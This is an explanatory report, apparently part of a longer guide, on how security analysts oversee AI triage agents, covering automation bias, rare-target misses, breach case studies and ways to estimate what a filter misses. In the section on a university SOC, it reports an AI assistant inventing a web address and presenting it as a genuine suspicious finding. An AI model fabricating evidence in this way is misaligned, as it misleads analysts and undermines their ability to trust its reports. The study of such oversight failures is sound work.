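The effect can be much larger for extremely rare targets. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players search for illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

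Researchers disagree about the cause. People may stop searching sooner because they expect to find nothing, or they may need more evidence before they report a target. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, argued that many misses are slips by people who have got used to answering "no" quickly. Participants missed far fewer targets when they could correct their last answer. In later experiments with realistic X-rays of luggage, this option did not eliminate the effect. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, studied 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most misses of rare targets to wandering attention.

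In most of this research, people examine pictures for seconds, whereas an analyst may spend ten minutes on an alert and look in several logs. In an email experiment that comes closer to security work, each participant handled 300 messages. Attacks were more likely to succeed when they made up 1% of the messages than when they made up 5% or 20%.

### How a filter changes what analysts expect

A filter makes real threats more common in the escalated queue and rarer among the dismissed alerts. This changes how much evidence an analyst should need before treating an alert as a threat. With the earlier break-even point, an alert deserves further action if the chance that it is real exceeds about 1%. The evidence needed is then

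required ratio = 0.01 / (odds that the alert is real before the analyst looks).

The ratio compares how likely the analyst's findings would be in an attack with how likely they would be if the activity were harmless.

| Alerts | Share that are real | Required ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All alerts, before the filter | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Escalated | 1 in 54 | 0.5 |
| Dismissed | 1 in 19,000 | 190 |

An analyst should keep investigating an escalated alert even if the findings mildly favour a harmless explanation. For a dismissed alert, the findings would have to be 190 times as likely in an attack as in harmless activity to justify further investigation. Two analysts, one reviewing escalated alerts and the other dismissed ones, could therefore both be right to make opposite decisions about identical log entries.

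The calculation applies only to evidence that the filter has not already used. If the agent dismissed a login because the user had logged in from the same address before, an analyst who treats those earlier logins as a second reason to close the alert counts the same evidence twice.

It can be good judgement to require stronger evidence for rare threats, but that doesn't justify looking less carefully for it. The risk of less careful checking is particularly high for dismissed alerts, because only one in 19,000 is a threat. That is almost 30 times rarer than the 0.15% cut-off below which players of the search game usually missed items.

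Automatic blocking can also make real threats harder to spot in the escalated queue. If it stopped nine of the ten daily threats before they reached the filter, the share of escalated alerts that were real would fall from one in 54 to about one in 530. The organisation would be safer overall, but its analysts would probably miss a larger share of the remaining threats.

### When rarely checking is rational

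In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Moray and Inagaki objected that a missed failure does not prove complacency. People who monitor several things can't look at them all at once, so even someone who divides their attention as well as possible will miss some failures. To prove complacency, researchers would have to work out the best achievable rate of checking and show that people check less than that.

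The objection is strong for triage. In the example, analysts would have to read, on average, about 19,000 dismissed alerts to find one real threat. At ten minutes each, that would take about 3,200 hours. If a missed threat did as much harm as losing 1,000 hours of analysts' time, leaving those alerts unread would be the right decision.

But the decision depends on the filter's miss rate, which can change. If a new language model raised the miss rate from 5% to 20%, about one in 4,700 dismissed alerts would be a real threat. Finding one would take about 800 hours, which is short enough to make reading the dismissed alerts worthwhile. Analysts who never open a dismissed alert would have no way to notice the change. Some checking can therefore be rational even if it finds too few threats to justify the time, because it shows whether the filter is still reliable enough to trust.

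*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the test that Moray and Inagaki's objection implies. It scores each way of dividing attention in a flight simulation and compares people's actual choices with the best-scoring one. In this model, the best checking strategy was the same however reliable the automation was, so a good record did not justify checking less.

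Even by this fairer standard, participants with constant, highly reliable automation checked poorly, because they used a less efficient strategy than they could have. But their checking became more efficient over time, when it should have got worse if reliable automation had been making them complacent. They may instead have been slow to learn how best to divide their attention. The difference matters because experience would correct slow learning but could make complacency worse.

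### How analysts used a deployed assistant

Analysts at one university SOC overruled their AI assistant almost always in the same direction. Banstola and colleagues examined 108 tickets on which six experienced analysts used the assistant between late April and the end of July 2026. The analysts kept at least some of its text on 91% of the tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%. They deleted its recommended action on 34 tickets.

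The table compares the verdicts. Some of the numbers follow from other totals in the paper.

| Assistant's verdict | Tickets | Analyst: malicious | Analyst: uncertain | Analyst: harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 30 | 22 | 1 | 7 |
| Uncertain | 40 | 2 | 12 | 26 |
| Harmless | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |

The analysts questioned the assistant's alarms but accepted all 38 of its "harmless" verdicts. Those verdicts may all have been right, since most alerts are harmless and the analysts knew the network well. But the analysts would also have accepted all 38 if they had stopped checking such verdicts. The study had no independent review to show which explanation was correct.

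Of the seven alarms that analysts closed as harmless, only one was a clear mistake by the assistant. The alert included a link to a known malware sample as background information, and the assistant wrote as though the malware were on the computer. The other six were judgement calls, including four in which the firewall had already blocked the traffic.

One analyst also found that the assistant had invented a web address and called it suspicious. The address appeared in neither the alert nor any search result, but the draft presented it no differently from a real finding. The analyst discovered the problem only by asking where the address had come from. Such questions were uncommon, since analysts sent follow-up messages of any kind on only 17 of the 108 tickets.

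The analysts tried the assistant on only three tickets in the first four weeks, and one insisted on repeating its lookups by hand. The researchers then made it attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted. The language model wrote the text but could not produce images, so analysts could treat a screenshot as genuine evidence. By the last four weeks, they were using the assistant on 48% of the SOC's tickets.

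Banstola and colleagues see the analysts' corrections as a reason to worry less about overtrust. They also point out that the assistant was unofficial and that analysts used it at their own risk, which would have encouraged caution. Official approval could weaken that caution. By the final two weeks, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

### The study of 148 analysts

A larger study found that AI made analysts more accurate, but the study provides little evidence about complacency. In July and August 2025, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), an industry body, randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts by hand or with an AI tool from Dropzone AI. One alert concerned a file store in Amazon's cloud, and the other concerned failed logins to a Microsoft identity service.

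| | File-store alert | Failed-login alert |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with AI, compared with manual work | 22% higher | 29% higher |
| Time saved with AI | 45% | 61% |

The researchers scored the answers against model answers written by experts. Reports by participants without AI became 27% less detailed as they went on, while those with AI kept up their level of detail. The alliance takes this as evidence that AI helps analysts resist fatigue, although participants handled only two alerts, far fewer than in a normal shift.

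Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) quotes the report's statement that the study focused on escalated alerts, for which "humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". The Cloud Security Alliance's published summaries describe no case in which the AI gave a wrong verdict. Its *SOC Analyst Fatigue* lists measures of accuracy, speed, confidence and attitudes to AI, but not of how often participants caught the tool's mistakes.

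If the AI tool tested in the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) was right about both alerts, a participant who copied its answer without checking would have scored well. The study is therefore good evidence that a useful tool helps people with cases like these, but it doesn't show whether they would notice when the tool failed. It reports that 94% of participants came away with a more positive view of AI in security, which could make them more willing to use a good tool but also slower to question a bad verdict.

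Dropzone AI supported the project and is a corporate member of the alliance, which says that the company had no influence on the research.

### Deliberately wrong advice in medicine

Medical researchers have deliberately given doctors wrong advice to test how they respond. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of cancer risk. Each mammogram came with a suggestion presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

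| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped somewhat, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The figures don't show how many the radiologists would have misread without a suggestion, so we can't attribute the whole drop to automation bias. The radiologists also had to choose among several categories, which leaves more room for a suggestion to sway them than a choice between "threat" and "harmless" does.

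*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) had a better comparison group. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases with advice from a language model. Half the doctors received sound advice on every case, while the other half received advice with deliberate errors on three of the six. The second group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the first. Since only half of the second group's cases had faulty advice, the drop on those cases was probably about twice the overall difference.

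All of these doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training did not prevent the problem, though it may have helped. The study had no untrained group for comparison.

### Whether people lose the skill to check

People who rely on AI for long enough may also become less able to work without it. The best-known evidence comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared doctors' examinations without AI before and after the centres began using it for some patients. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

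The study was not randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed over the same period. Still, the drop was large for doctors who were already experienced, and it appeared within months.

No comparable measurement exists for security analysts. The risk may be greater for beginners, who learn what normal activity looks like by closing many harmless alerts. The university SOC that Banstola and colleagues studied also trained students. The researchers offered the assistant only to analysts whom the SOC's managers considered more experienced, to reduce the chance that its errors would go unnoticed. If an agent takes over most tier 1 work, an organisation will need another way to give analysts that experience.

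### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Some experimental evidence supports asking people to judge a case before they see the AI's verdict. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two other ways of making people think before accepting advice, such as making them wait for it. In an experiment with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals, these methods reduced overreliance more than explanations alone did, but did not eliminate it. Participants liked the most effective designs least. In a SOC, judging first also takes more of the analyst's time, because the analyst has to investigate before the agent can save any effort.

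Showing evidence makes checking easier but doesn't guarantee that people check better. The screenshots in the university SOC let analysts confirm a result at a glance, and they protect against invented results. They protect less well against the failure behind many of the misses in ALERT-BENCH, where an agent searched for the wrong thing and found nothing. A genuine screenshot of an empty search can make a bad dismissal look well supported. A report that also listed the searches the agent had not run would give the analyst something to question.

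Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Letting people experience an aid's failures works better against complacency than warnings or general training. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, found that people who had seen an aid fail during training checked its later advice more thoroughly, though still not completely.

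Practice with known threats can also help people find rare ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students search for a letter that appeared in 10% of trials. When the researchers mixed in extra trials with known answers and gave feedback on them, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the extra trials worked by making the target seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets similar to those practised. SOC analysts who practise only on phishing emails may therefore get no better at spotting a stolen cloud password.

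Becker and colleagues also list methods that failed to remove the effect of rarity, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of an image they had not yet looked at. Having a second person search gave mixed results. Slowing analysts down, or adding a second analyst who also expects to find nothing, may therefore help less than managers hope.

### What the EU AI Act requires

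Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Providers must also enable them to stay aware of what the article calls automation bias, the possible tendency to rely too much on the system's output, particularly when the system gives information or recommendations for human decisions.

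These duties were due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that triage emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices.

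Many SOC triage agents will probably fall outside Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but its introductory text excludes components intended solely for cybersecurity.

Where Article 14 does apply, it requires awareness of automation bias but sets no standard for how many wrong verdicts people must catch. The doctors in Qazi's experiment had trained to evaluate AI output critically and still followed bad advice. A hospital would have to test its staff with wrong verdicts to find out whether its oversight worked, and the article does not explicitly require such tests.

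## When data is missing, sensors fail or warnings are ignored

A triage agent can investigate only what detectors and logs give it, and its escalations matter only if somebody acts on them. The failures at the credit agency Equifax, TD Bank, the software company 3CX and the retailer Target happened mostly before or after triage, so a better model alone would not have prevented them.

### A detector that could not read the traffic

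In 2017, attackers stole from Equifax the personal data of about 148 million people. *Data Protection* (2018), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, draws on Equifax's documents and interviews with its staff to reconstruct the theft. The attackers got in through a website where people dispute errors in their credit records. From 13 May they ran about 9,000 database queries and sent the results out in small amounts over encrypted connections.

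Equifax had a device that inspected network traffic for attacks. To read encrypted traffic, the device needed a valid digital certificate, a file that systems use to prove their identity. The certificate had expired, so encrypted traffic passed through without inspection. The device raised no alert about the theft, and staff saw nothing unusual. On 29 July, an administrator replaced the certificate during a routine equipment check. Once inspection resumed, the administrator recognised signs of an intrusion, which had lasted about 76 days.

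Official accounts differ on how long the device had not been inspecting traffic. GAO puts the certificate's expiry about ten months before the breach, while the House Oversight Committee's *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018) says the certificate went 19 months without renewal. On either account, the device missed the whole theft. The committee also found that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

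An empty queue looks the same whether nothing has happened or nothing has been recorded. This is dangerous when agents treat an empty search as a sign of safety, as those in ALERT-BENCH often did. Even AIDA's separate label for failed searches would not have helped at Equifax, because a search of the device's alerts would have succeeded and found nothing. An agent would also have needed to know when the device last inspected encrypted traffic.

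### How to notice that data has stopped

The simplest check is an alarm that goes off when a source falls silent for too long. If a source produces an average of λ records a day, at random, the chance of receiving none for t days is

P = e^(−λt)

A SOC could set the alarm to go off after a silence that has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening while the source is working, which gives t = 6.9/λ.

| Average output | Silence that should set off the alarm |
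|---|---|
| 100 records a day | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 1 record a day | 7 days |
| 1 record a month | 7 months |

Real activity drops at night and at weekends, so it's better to compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks.

The last row shows why counting alerts is a poor way to monitor a detector for rare attacks. Counting what the detector examines is better. Equifax could have compared the number of encrypted connections passing through the device with the number it inspected, and the second number would have dropped to zero when the certificate expired. An alarm on the device's total output might have missed the fault if the device was still inspecting unencrypted traffic.

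A SOC can also send a harmless test event through the whole chain, from the detector to the analyst's queue. Equifax could have sent an encrypted request that resembled an attack each day, with an alarm if no alert followed, which would have exposed the fault within about a day. Reminders to renew certificates are cheaper, but they work only if somebody has listed the certificate and somebody acts on the reminder.

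Each test checks only the path it takes, so a single test would not have revealed the other expired certificates. Security researcher Kevin Beaumont, quoted in Tech Monitor, pointed out that 67 of Equifax's web applications could not have produced intrusion alerts for almost two years. Tests should also go through the same steps as ordinary alerts. If a SOC writes a rule that closes every event from the test machine, a successful test no longer shows that an ordinary alert would reach an analyst.

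### Payments that no rule examined

Equifax's detector stopped working without anyone noticing, whereas TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, chose not to monitor most of its transactions. TD Bank admitted this in the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, part of the bank's 2024 plea agreement. The department says the bank will pay $1.8 billion in penalties under the agreement.

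Between January 2018 and April 2024, TD Bank's automated monitoring system left out 92% of transactions by number and 74% by value, or 14.6 billion transactions worth $18.3 trillion. Since about 2011, the bank had left out most cheques, transfers between its own accounts and all domestic payments through the automated clearing house, a US network for bank-to-bank payments.

The figures imply that the average monitored transaction was about four times as large as the average unmonitored one, so the choice was not completely arbitrary. But it sharply limited what the rest of the chain could catch. Suppose criminal transactions were spread evenly across all transactions, the rules flagged every criminal transaction they examined, and a triage agent passed on 95% of those. The bank would still catch only 0.08 × 0.95 = 7.6% of criminal transactions by number. The agent's measured recall would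 be 95%, because the measurement would exclude transactions it never received.

Staff knew about the gap. In 2012, employees proposed rules for domestic clearing-house payments, and an executive rejected them. Another employee tried again in 2019 and 2020. Senior managers wanted to keep the compliance budget flat, and the bank never systematically reviewed what it had excluded.

Law enforcement exposed much of the laundering. In April 2022 it alerted the bank to a group of shell companies that claimed to trade in gold, diamonds and jewellery. Their accounts had been open for more than 13 months and had moved nearly $120 million. The bank did not discover that five of its employees had helped launderers until after police arrested one of them in October 2023.

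The most relevant check is an inventory of everything the bank does not monitor, with a reason, a named owner and a review date for each exclusion. But an inventory alone would have changed little at TD Bank, because the people who controlled the budget already knew about the largest gaps. It would have had to go to people who could overrule them, such as the board or the regulator.

### Rules that outlast their reasons

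Some of TD Bank's gaps began as temporary or reasonable decisions that nobody revisited.

| Decision | When | What the bank then missed |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off rules for large cash deposits by businesses, intending to recalibrate them | About 2011 to late 2022 | Hundreds of millions of dollars moved by two laundering networks |
| Stopped updating its list of the highest-risk countries | After 2013 | Countries such as Jamaica and the Dominican Republic, where staff repeatedly found suspicious cash withdrawals |
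| Applied rules for bank wires to the payment app Zelle | August 2020 | Almost all suspicious Zelle activity |

The cash rules would have raised about 161 alerts on the gold and jewellery group's main account, or roughly three a week, and another 271 on business accounts controlled by a network led by Da Ying Sze, who later pleaded guilty. Reading all 432 alerts at ten minutes each would take 72 hours. Switching the rules off saved more time than that, because they would also have raised alerts on innocent businesses, and a bank investigation may take much longer than ten minutes.

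An expiry date would have forced someone to reconsider the decision to switch the rules off. If the bank had switched them off for 90 days at a time, they would have come back on automatically unless someone signed a renewal. Keeping them off until late 2022 would have taken more than 40 renewals.

A time limit on an exception has to take effect automatically. In August 2020, an understaffed team that handled suspicious-activity reports from branches began telling branches not to report certain customers again unless the activity changed or went on for more than 60 days. Sze's network was among those customers. Branch staff had to keep track of the 60 days themselves, and several took the instruction to mean that the bank accepted the activity. In February 2021, a branch employee saw the network buy more than $1 million of bank cheques with cash in one day and asked how that was not money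 laundering, and a colleague replied that it "100% is".

The Zelle rules failed in a different way, because they were switched on but their thresholds were too high for the activity the bank allowed. They flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or transferred more than $9,000 in five days, but the bank capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 in 30 days. A customer who sent $2,000 every six days would reach the cap without ever exceeding $2,000 in a five-day period. In July 2021, executives told the regulator that the bank was monitoring Zelle with these rules. This was true, but a few simulated payments in a test copy of the system would have shown that the rules almost never raised an alert.

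TD Bank could find such mismatches through threshold testing, in which staff check activity just below a rule's cut-off for cases they should have reported. If they find enough, they lower the cut-off. From 2018 to 2022, the bank ran this test on only one of its roughly 40 US rules. Over the same period it added no rules, and most of the few changes it made reduced the number of alerts.

A triage agent can go out of date in the same way. Suppose its instructions say that a company has staff in Brazil, but the company has since closed its office there. The agent may still accept logins from Brazil as normal, which lowers its recall even though its model hasn't changed. New kinds of attack can have the same effect, and attackers may manipulate the data that a filter reads. A SOC therefore needs to retest an agent when the organisation or the threats change, as well as when it replaces the model.

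### A trusted program that looked like a false alarm

In March 2023, customers of 3CX, which makes internet phone software, began receiving security alerts about its desktop program. Attackers linked to North Korea had broken into 3CX's network and added malicious code to the program before the company released it. *DPRK state-linked cyber actors conduct software supply chain attacks* (2023), an advisory from South Korea's NIS and Britain's NCSC, reports that the installer carried a valid digital signature. The malicious code waited at least seven days before contacting the attackers, while the program ran normally. It could then download further code that stole browser histories and account information.

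On 22 March, a customer asked on 3CX's forum whether others were getting alerts from the security product SentinelOne. Goodin (2023) reported in *3CX knew its app was flagged as malicious but took no action* that 3CX's support team knew about the alerts but took no action for a week. When one customer suggested that 3CX contact SentinelOne directly, support replied that there were too many antivirus companies to call and left it to customers, according to Techdirt's *3CX Knew Its App Was Being Flagged By AV Platforms*.

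3CX's chief executive, Nick Galea, explained the decision in CyberScoop's *‘They outsmarted us.’ 3CX CEO acknowledges mistakes handling potential supply chain cyberattack*. Security products often flagged internet-phone programs by mistake, so the company did not take the warning very seriously. It uploaded the program to VirusTotal, a site that runs files through many antivirus engines, and none flagged it. Galea said in Vumetric's *3CX thought supply chain attack was a false positive* (2023) that a second check a few days later gave the same result. The company responded only after the security firm CrowdStrike reported the attack on 29 March.

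Earlier false alarms suggested that this one was probably false too, but could not prove it. If, hypothetically, 3CX had seen 50 such warnings and all had been false, up to 6% of such warnings could still plausibly be real. That risk is far too high to dismiss after a quick check when a program has 12 million daily users.

The VirusTotal result was also weaker evidence than it seemed. The alerts were about what the program did on customers' computers, while a file scan mainly checks whether a file resembles known malware. Repeating the scan added little because it was nearly the same test on the same file. Asking SentinelOne what the program had done would have provided new evidence.

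Some of 3CX's customers made the same mistake. Fortinet, a security company, says many organisations took the alerts for false positives and told their security products to ignore the program. Almost a week later, the program began behaving suspiciously in other ways on affected computers, which a broad exception could also hide. Elastic advised customers not to make exceptions for alerts about 3CX injecting code into other programs, whichever security product they used.

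Narrow exceptions that expired quickly would have helped these customers most. An exception for one kind of alert would have left the others active, and a two-day exception created on 22 March would have expired five days before CrowdStrike's report. 3CX would have benefited from reopening the dismissed warning when more customers and other security products reported the same program. Many reports from users of one product may come from a single faulty rule, so a report from a second product is stronger evidence than another from the first.

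The alerts helped a lot where people heeded them. The British and South Korean authorities say the harm was limited because security products on customers' computers detected the malicious update quickly.

### Warnings that reached people who did nothing

The 2013 Target breach, in which a SOC in Bangalore escalated an alert and the SOC in Minneapolis did nothing, lasted long enough for the company to receive several warnings. The Senate Commerce Committee's *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) gives this timeline:

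| Date (2013) | Attackers | Target's systems and staff |
|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Enter the network | |
| 15–28 November | Test card-stealing malware on a few tills | Antivirus software flags a server around 28 November |
| 30 November | Finish infecting most tills and install malware for sending the data out | The detection tool FireEye raises its first alerts, on the same server |
| 2–3 December | Install new versions and start sending card data out | FireEye raises more alerts |
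| 12 December | Continue sending data | The Justice Department notifies Target |
| 15 December | Lose access | Target confirms the breach and removes most of the malware |

The committee's staff compiled the timeline from press reports and expert analyses before Target had finished its own investigation, so some details may be wrong. Target's executives testified that they learned of the breach from the Justice Department. The company went back through its logs and found the FireEye alerts only after that, according to The Daily Dot, which retold a Businessweek investigation.

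The first FireEye alert came about two days before card data began leaving the network. The attackers stole details of 40 million payment cards and personal data on up to 70 million customers. FireEye had also identified the outside servers that were to receive the data. But the alert had the generic name "malware.binary", and the committee's staff suggest that analysts may have taken it for a false alarm if the tool raised alerts often. It is unclear whether the Minneapolis team judged the alert to be false or never properly assessed it.

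Each possibility calls for a different check. If nobody assessed the alert, it should have passed automatically to someone else after a fixed time. A test alert that required a reply from Minneapolis could have revealed the problem in advance, provided the staff did not know it was a test.

If someone dismissed the first alert, later alerts about the same server were a reason to reopen it. Suppose an escalated alert has a 1 in 54 chance of being real, as in the earlier example, and a second, independent warning about the same machine is ten times as likely during an attack as otherwise. The second warning would raise the odds from 1:53 to 10:53, a probability of about 16%. A third such warning would raise it to about 65%. An analyst who judged each alert separately would still consider all three weak.

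FireEye's repeated alerts were not fully independent, since they came from one tool and concerned versions of the same malware. The antivirus warning was more valuable because it came from a different product. A reopening rule could give more weight to alerts from different detectors, which would also stop one noisy detector from repeatedly reopening its own false alarms.

TD Bank had a similar problem with warnings that nobody acted on. Throughout 2020, one executive received regular reports flagging accounts linked to Sze's network, including those of two companies that had bought $8.5 million of bank cheques. The executive did not read the reports carefully, assuming that other executives also received them, but nobody else was sent them. If the bank had required a named person to record a decision on each report, it would at least have noticed that the decisions were missing.

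A decision to act can have no effect if nobody has time to carry it out. Between 2018 and 2021, TD Bank took an average of almost four months to close the accounts of customers it had decided were too risky to keep. For much of that time, one employee handled thousands of closure requests a year. Customers moved another $5.16 billion through accounts that were waiting to be closed. An alarm for overdue cases is therefore needed just as much after the analyst's decision as before it.

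Reopening a dismissed case also depends on keeping the evidence. Equifax could work out what data was taken because the attackers had not erased its logs. If a SOC deletes the data behind dismissed alerts after 30 days, it cannot re-examine an alert when a related attack is discovered three months later.

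## How to estimate what the filter has missed

A SOC that keeps the evidence behind dismissed alerts can also use it to estimate how good its filter is. Recall depends on two numbers:

recall = threats caught / (threats caught + threats missed)

Analysts learn how many threats the filter caught by investigating the alerts it escalates. The missed threats are among the dismissed alerts, which hardly anyone opens.

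Statisticians call this a problem of selective labels, a label being the confirmed answer for a case. The problem is worse here because the filter escalated alerts that looked different from the ones it dismissed. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) give a medical example of how misleading the labelled cases can be in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*. They trained three models on electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity, from patients whom doctors had sent for an invasive examination of the heart's arteries. The models predicted which patients would need an artery opened or bypassed. Each model's score was the chance that it ranked a patient with that outcome above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

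The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among patients who had the examination, but only 0.38 to 0.48, worse than guessing, among patients whom doctors had not tested. Some of the drop may come from a change of outcome, because the researchers had to use serious heart events within 30 days for untested patients. Schubert and colleagues also identify a more general cause, which is that doctors usually examine a patient with a normal ECG only if something else worries them, such as the symptoms. A normal ECG can therefore be associated with serious disease among tested patients, and a model may learn this link even though it doesn't hold for other patients.

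The same could happen in a SOC. If analysts investigate an ordinary-looking login only when an employee has phoned to report something odd, many of the ordinary-looking logins with a confirmed answer will be attacks. Analysts could infer little from a model's results on those logins about the thousands that nobody investigated.

### Why agreement with analysts is not recall

Vendors often report the rate at which their AI agrees with analysts. Elastic reported 92% agreement, up from 60%, based on comparing the AI's verdict with the reason the analyst gave for closing the case. The analyst can see the AI's summary before deciding, and can close the case with a one-click button labelled "Close Case: AI Correct", which also fills in the closure notes.

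When the figure was about 60%, the summaries were wrong so often that analysts had stopped reading them, and their verdicts were therefore fairly independent of the AI's. After the improvements, analysts began to check the summary and close the case straight away. So the AI's verdicts may have got better, the analysts may have started to follow them, or both.

Research on other tasks suggests that the second effect can be large. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people label excerpts from community conversations by theme. GPT-4's F1 score was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked unaided, but the same answers scored 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. In *The LLM Effect*, a much smaller study of four policy specialists, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) found the effect among experts too. The model's recall was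 57.7% against the specialists' unaided labels and 79.5% against labels they made after seeing its output.

Choosing a theme for a conversation is more subjective than deciding whether a login is an attack, so the effect may be smaller in a SOC. Elastic's agents probably did improve, since the company gave them instructions for each detection rule, information about the user and the past 30 days of closed cases. But the rise from 60% to 92% doesn't measure how much they improved.

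Elastic tells its pattern-finding agent to treat the reason an analyst gave for closing a past case as the truth, so the agent will tend to repeat analysts' mistaken dismissals. An analyst who trusts the agent will then confirm the mistake, which raises the agreement rate.

Even if analysts worked independently and never made mistakes, you couldn't calculate the AI's recall, the share of real threats it catches, from how often it agrees with them. Suppose they review 1,000 cases, 50 of them real, and the AI agrees with them on 92%. Its recall is 100% if all 80 disagreements are false alarms, but zero if 50 are missed attacks and 30 are false alarms.

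When threats are rare, a useless filter can look excellent. In the example with 10,000 alerts a day, of which 10 are real, a program that dismissed every alert would agree with a perfect analyst 99.9% of the time, and its negative predictive value would also be 99.9%.

Low published miss rates can have the same weakness. Wei and colleagues describe earlier triage systems that learn from analysts' past decisions and have few reported false negatives. If the test also treats those decisions as the correct answers, dismissing an attack that analysts always overlooked counts as correct.

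### Stellar Cyber's 99.7%

The security company Stellar Cyber announced in 2026 that its triage software had reached the same verdict as human analysts 99.7% of the time. The announcement, reported in Help Net Security's *Stellar Cyber's Auto-Triage AI matches human analysts 99.7% of the time*, describes 124 days of customer trials covering 138,475 alerts. Stellar Cyber calls the study independent, though the findings come from reports written at the end of its own customers' trials.

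The announcement has the software closing 64% of the 138,475 alerts as false positives and escalating 15%. The counts in another article, Help Net Security's *Analysts got 19 minutes back every hour*, are about a tenth of what those percentages imply:

| | Announced share | That share of 138,475 alerts | Reported count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed as false positives | 64% | about 88,600 | 8,047 |
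| Escalated as real threats | 15% | about 20,800 | 1,875 |

The second article gives 64% as a share of the verdicts the software issued, which resolves the conflict. If 8,047 closures were 64% of the verdicts, there were about 12,570 verdicts, and 1,875 is also 15% of that total. So the software seems to have issued a verdict on only about 9% of the alerts. Neither article explains what happened to the other 126,000.

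The 99.7% could still be impressive. If it covers all 12,570 verdicts, there were about 38 disagreements. Even if all 38 were attacks the software missed, it would have caught 1,875 of 1,913, or 98%. But this holds only if analysts judged every case, including the 8,047 closures, without being influenced by the software's verdict. Neither article states how many closures analysts checked or whether they saw the verdict first. If they mostly checked escalations, the figure contains almost no information about misses.

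To estimate recall, a SOC needs evidence about threats that does not depend on the filter's verdicts. It can get this evidence by auditing dismissed alerts, planting known threats, comparing the filter with an independent search, or tracing later incidents back to the alerts they caused.

### Random audits

In a random audit, analysts investigate a random sample of dismissed alerts as if they had never been filtered. Often they find no threats, and the SOC then has to work out how many there could still be among the dismissed alerts that weren't sampled.

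If each dismissed alert has a probability p of being real, the chance that a sample of n contains no real threat is

(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

The chance that an audit finds nothing falls to 5% when np is about 3. An audit that finds nothing is therefore good evidence, at the usual 95% confidence level, that the miss rate is below 3/n. Drug researchers use this "rule of three" to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that did not appear in their trials, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains.

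In the 10,000-alert example, the filter catches an average of 9.5 real threats a day and dismisses 9,491 alerts. If analysts read a random sample of these dismissals over several weeks and find no threats, the results are:

| Dismissed alerts read | Misses a day that remain plausible | Lowest plausible recall | Reading time at ten minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | up to 95 | 9% | 50 hours |
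| 3,000 | up to 9.5 | 50% | 500 hours |
| 30,000 | up to 0.95 | 91% | 5,000 hours |

After 500 hours of work without finding a miss, the SOC still can't rule out that the filter loses as many threats as it catches. Reading 30,000 alerts and finding no misses would give a much better answer, but the filter in the example misses half a threat a day on average, so the chance of that result is only about one in five. The SOC would more probably find one or two misses, and would then have to accept a wider range or keep reading.

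Marchant and Rubinstein (2020), in *Needle in a Haystack*, show how the cost depends on the base rate. If analysts sample from all alerts, escalated and dismissed, the number they need is approximately

n = R(1 − R) / (s² × ε)

where R is the recall, s the standard error that the SOC will accept and ε the base rate. To measure a recall of 95% to within about five percentage points either way (s = 0.025), analysts would need about 760 alerts if one in ten were real. If one in 1,000 were real, they would need 76,000.

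The formulas assume that the auditors are always right. Suppose they mistake 1% of harmless alerts for attacks. In a sample of 3,000, they would report about 30 misses, none of which is likely to be real. Scaling that up to all dismissals would give an estimate of 95 misses a day and a recall of 9%, for a filter whose true recall is 95%. Every apparent miss therefore needs a thorough second investigation.

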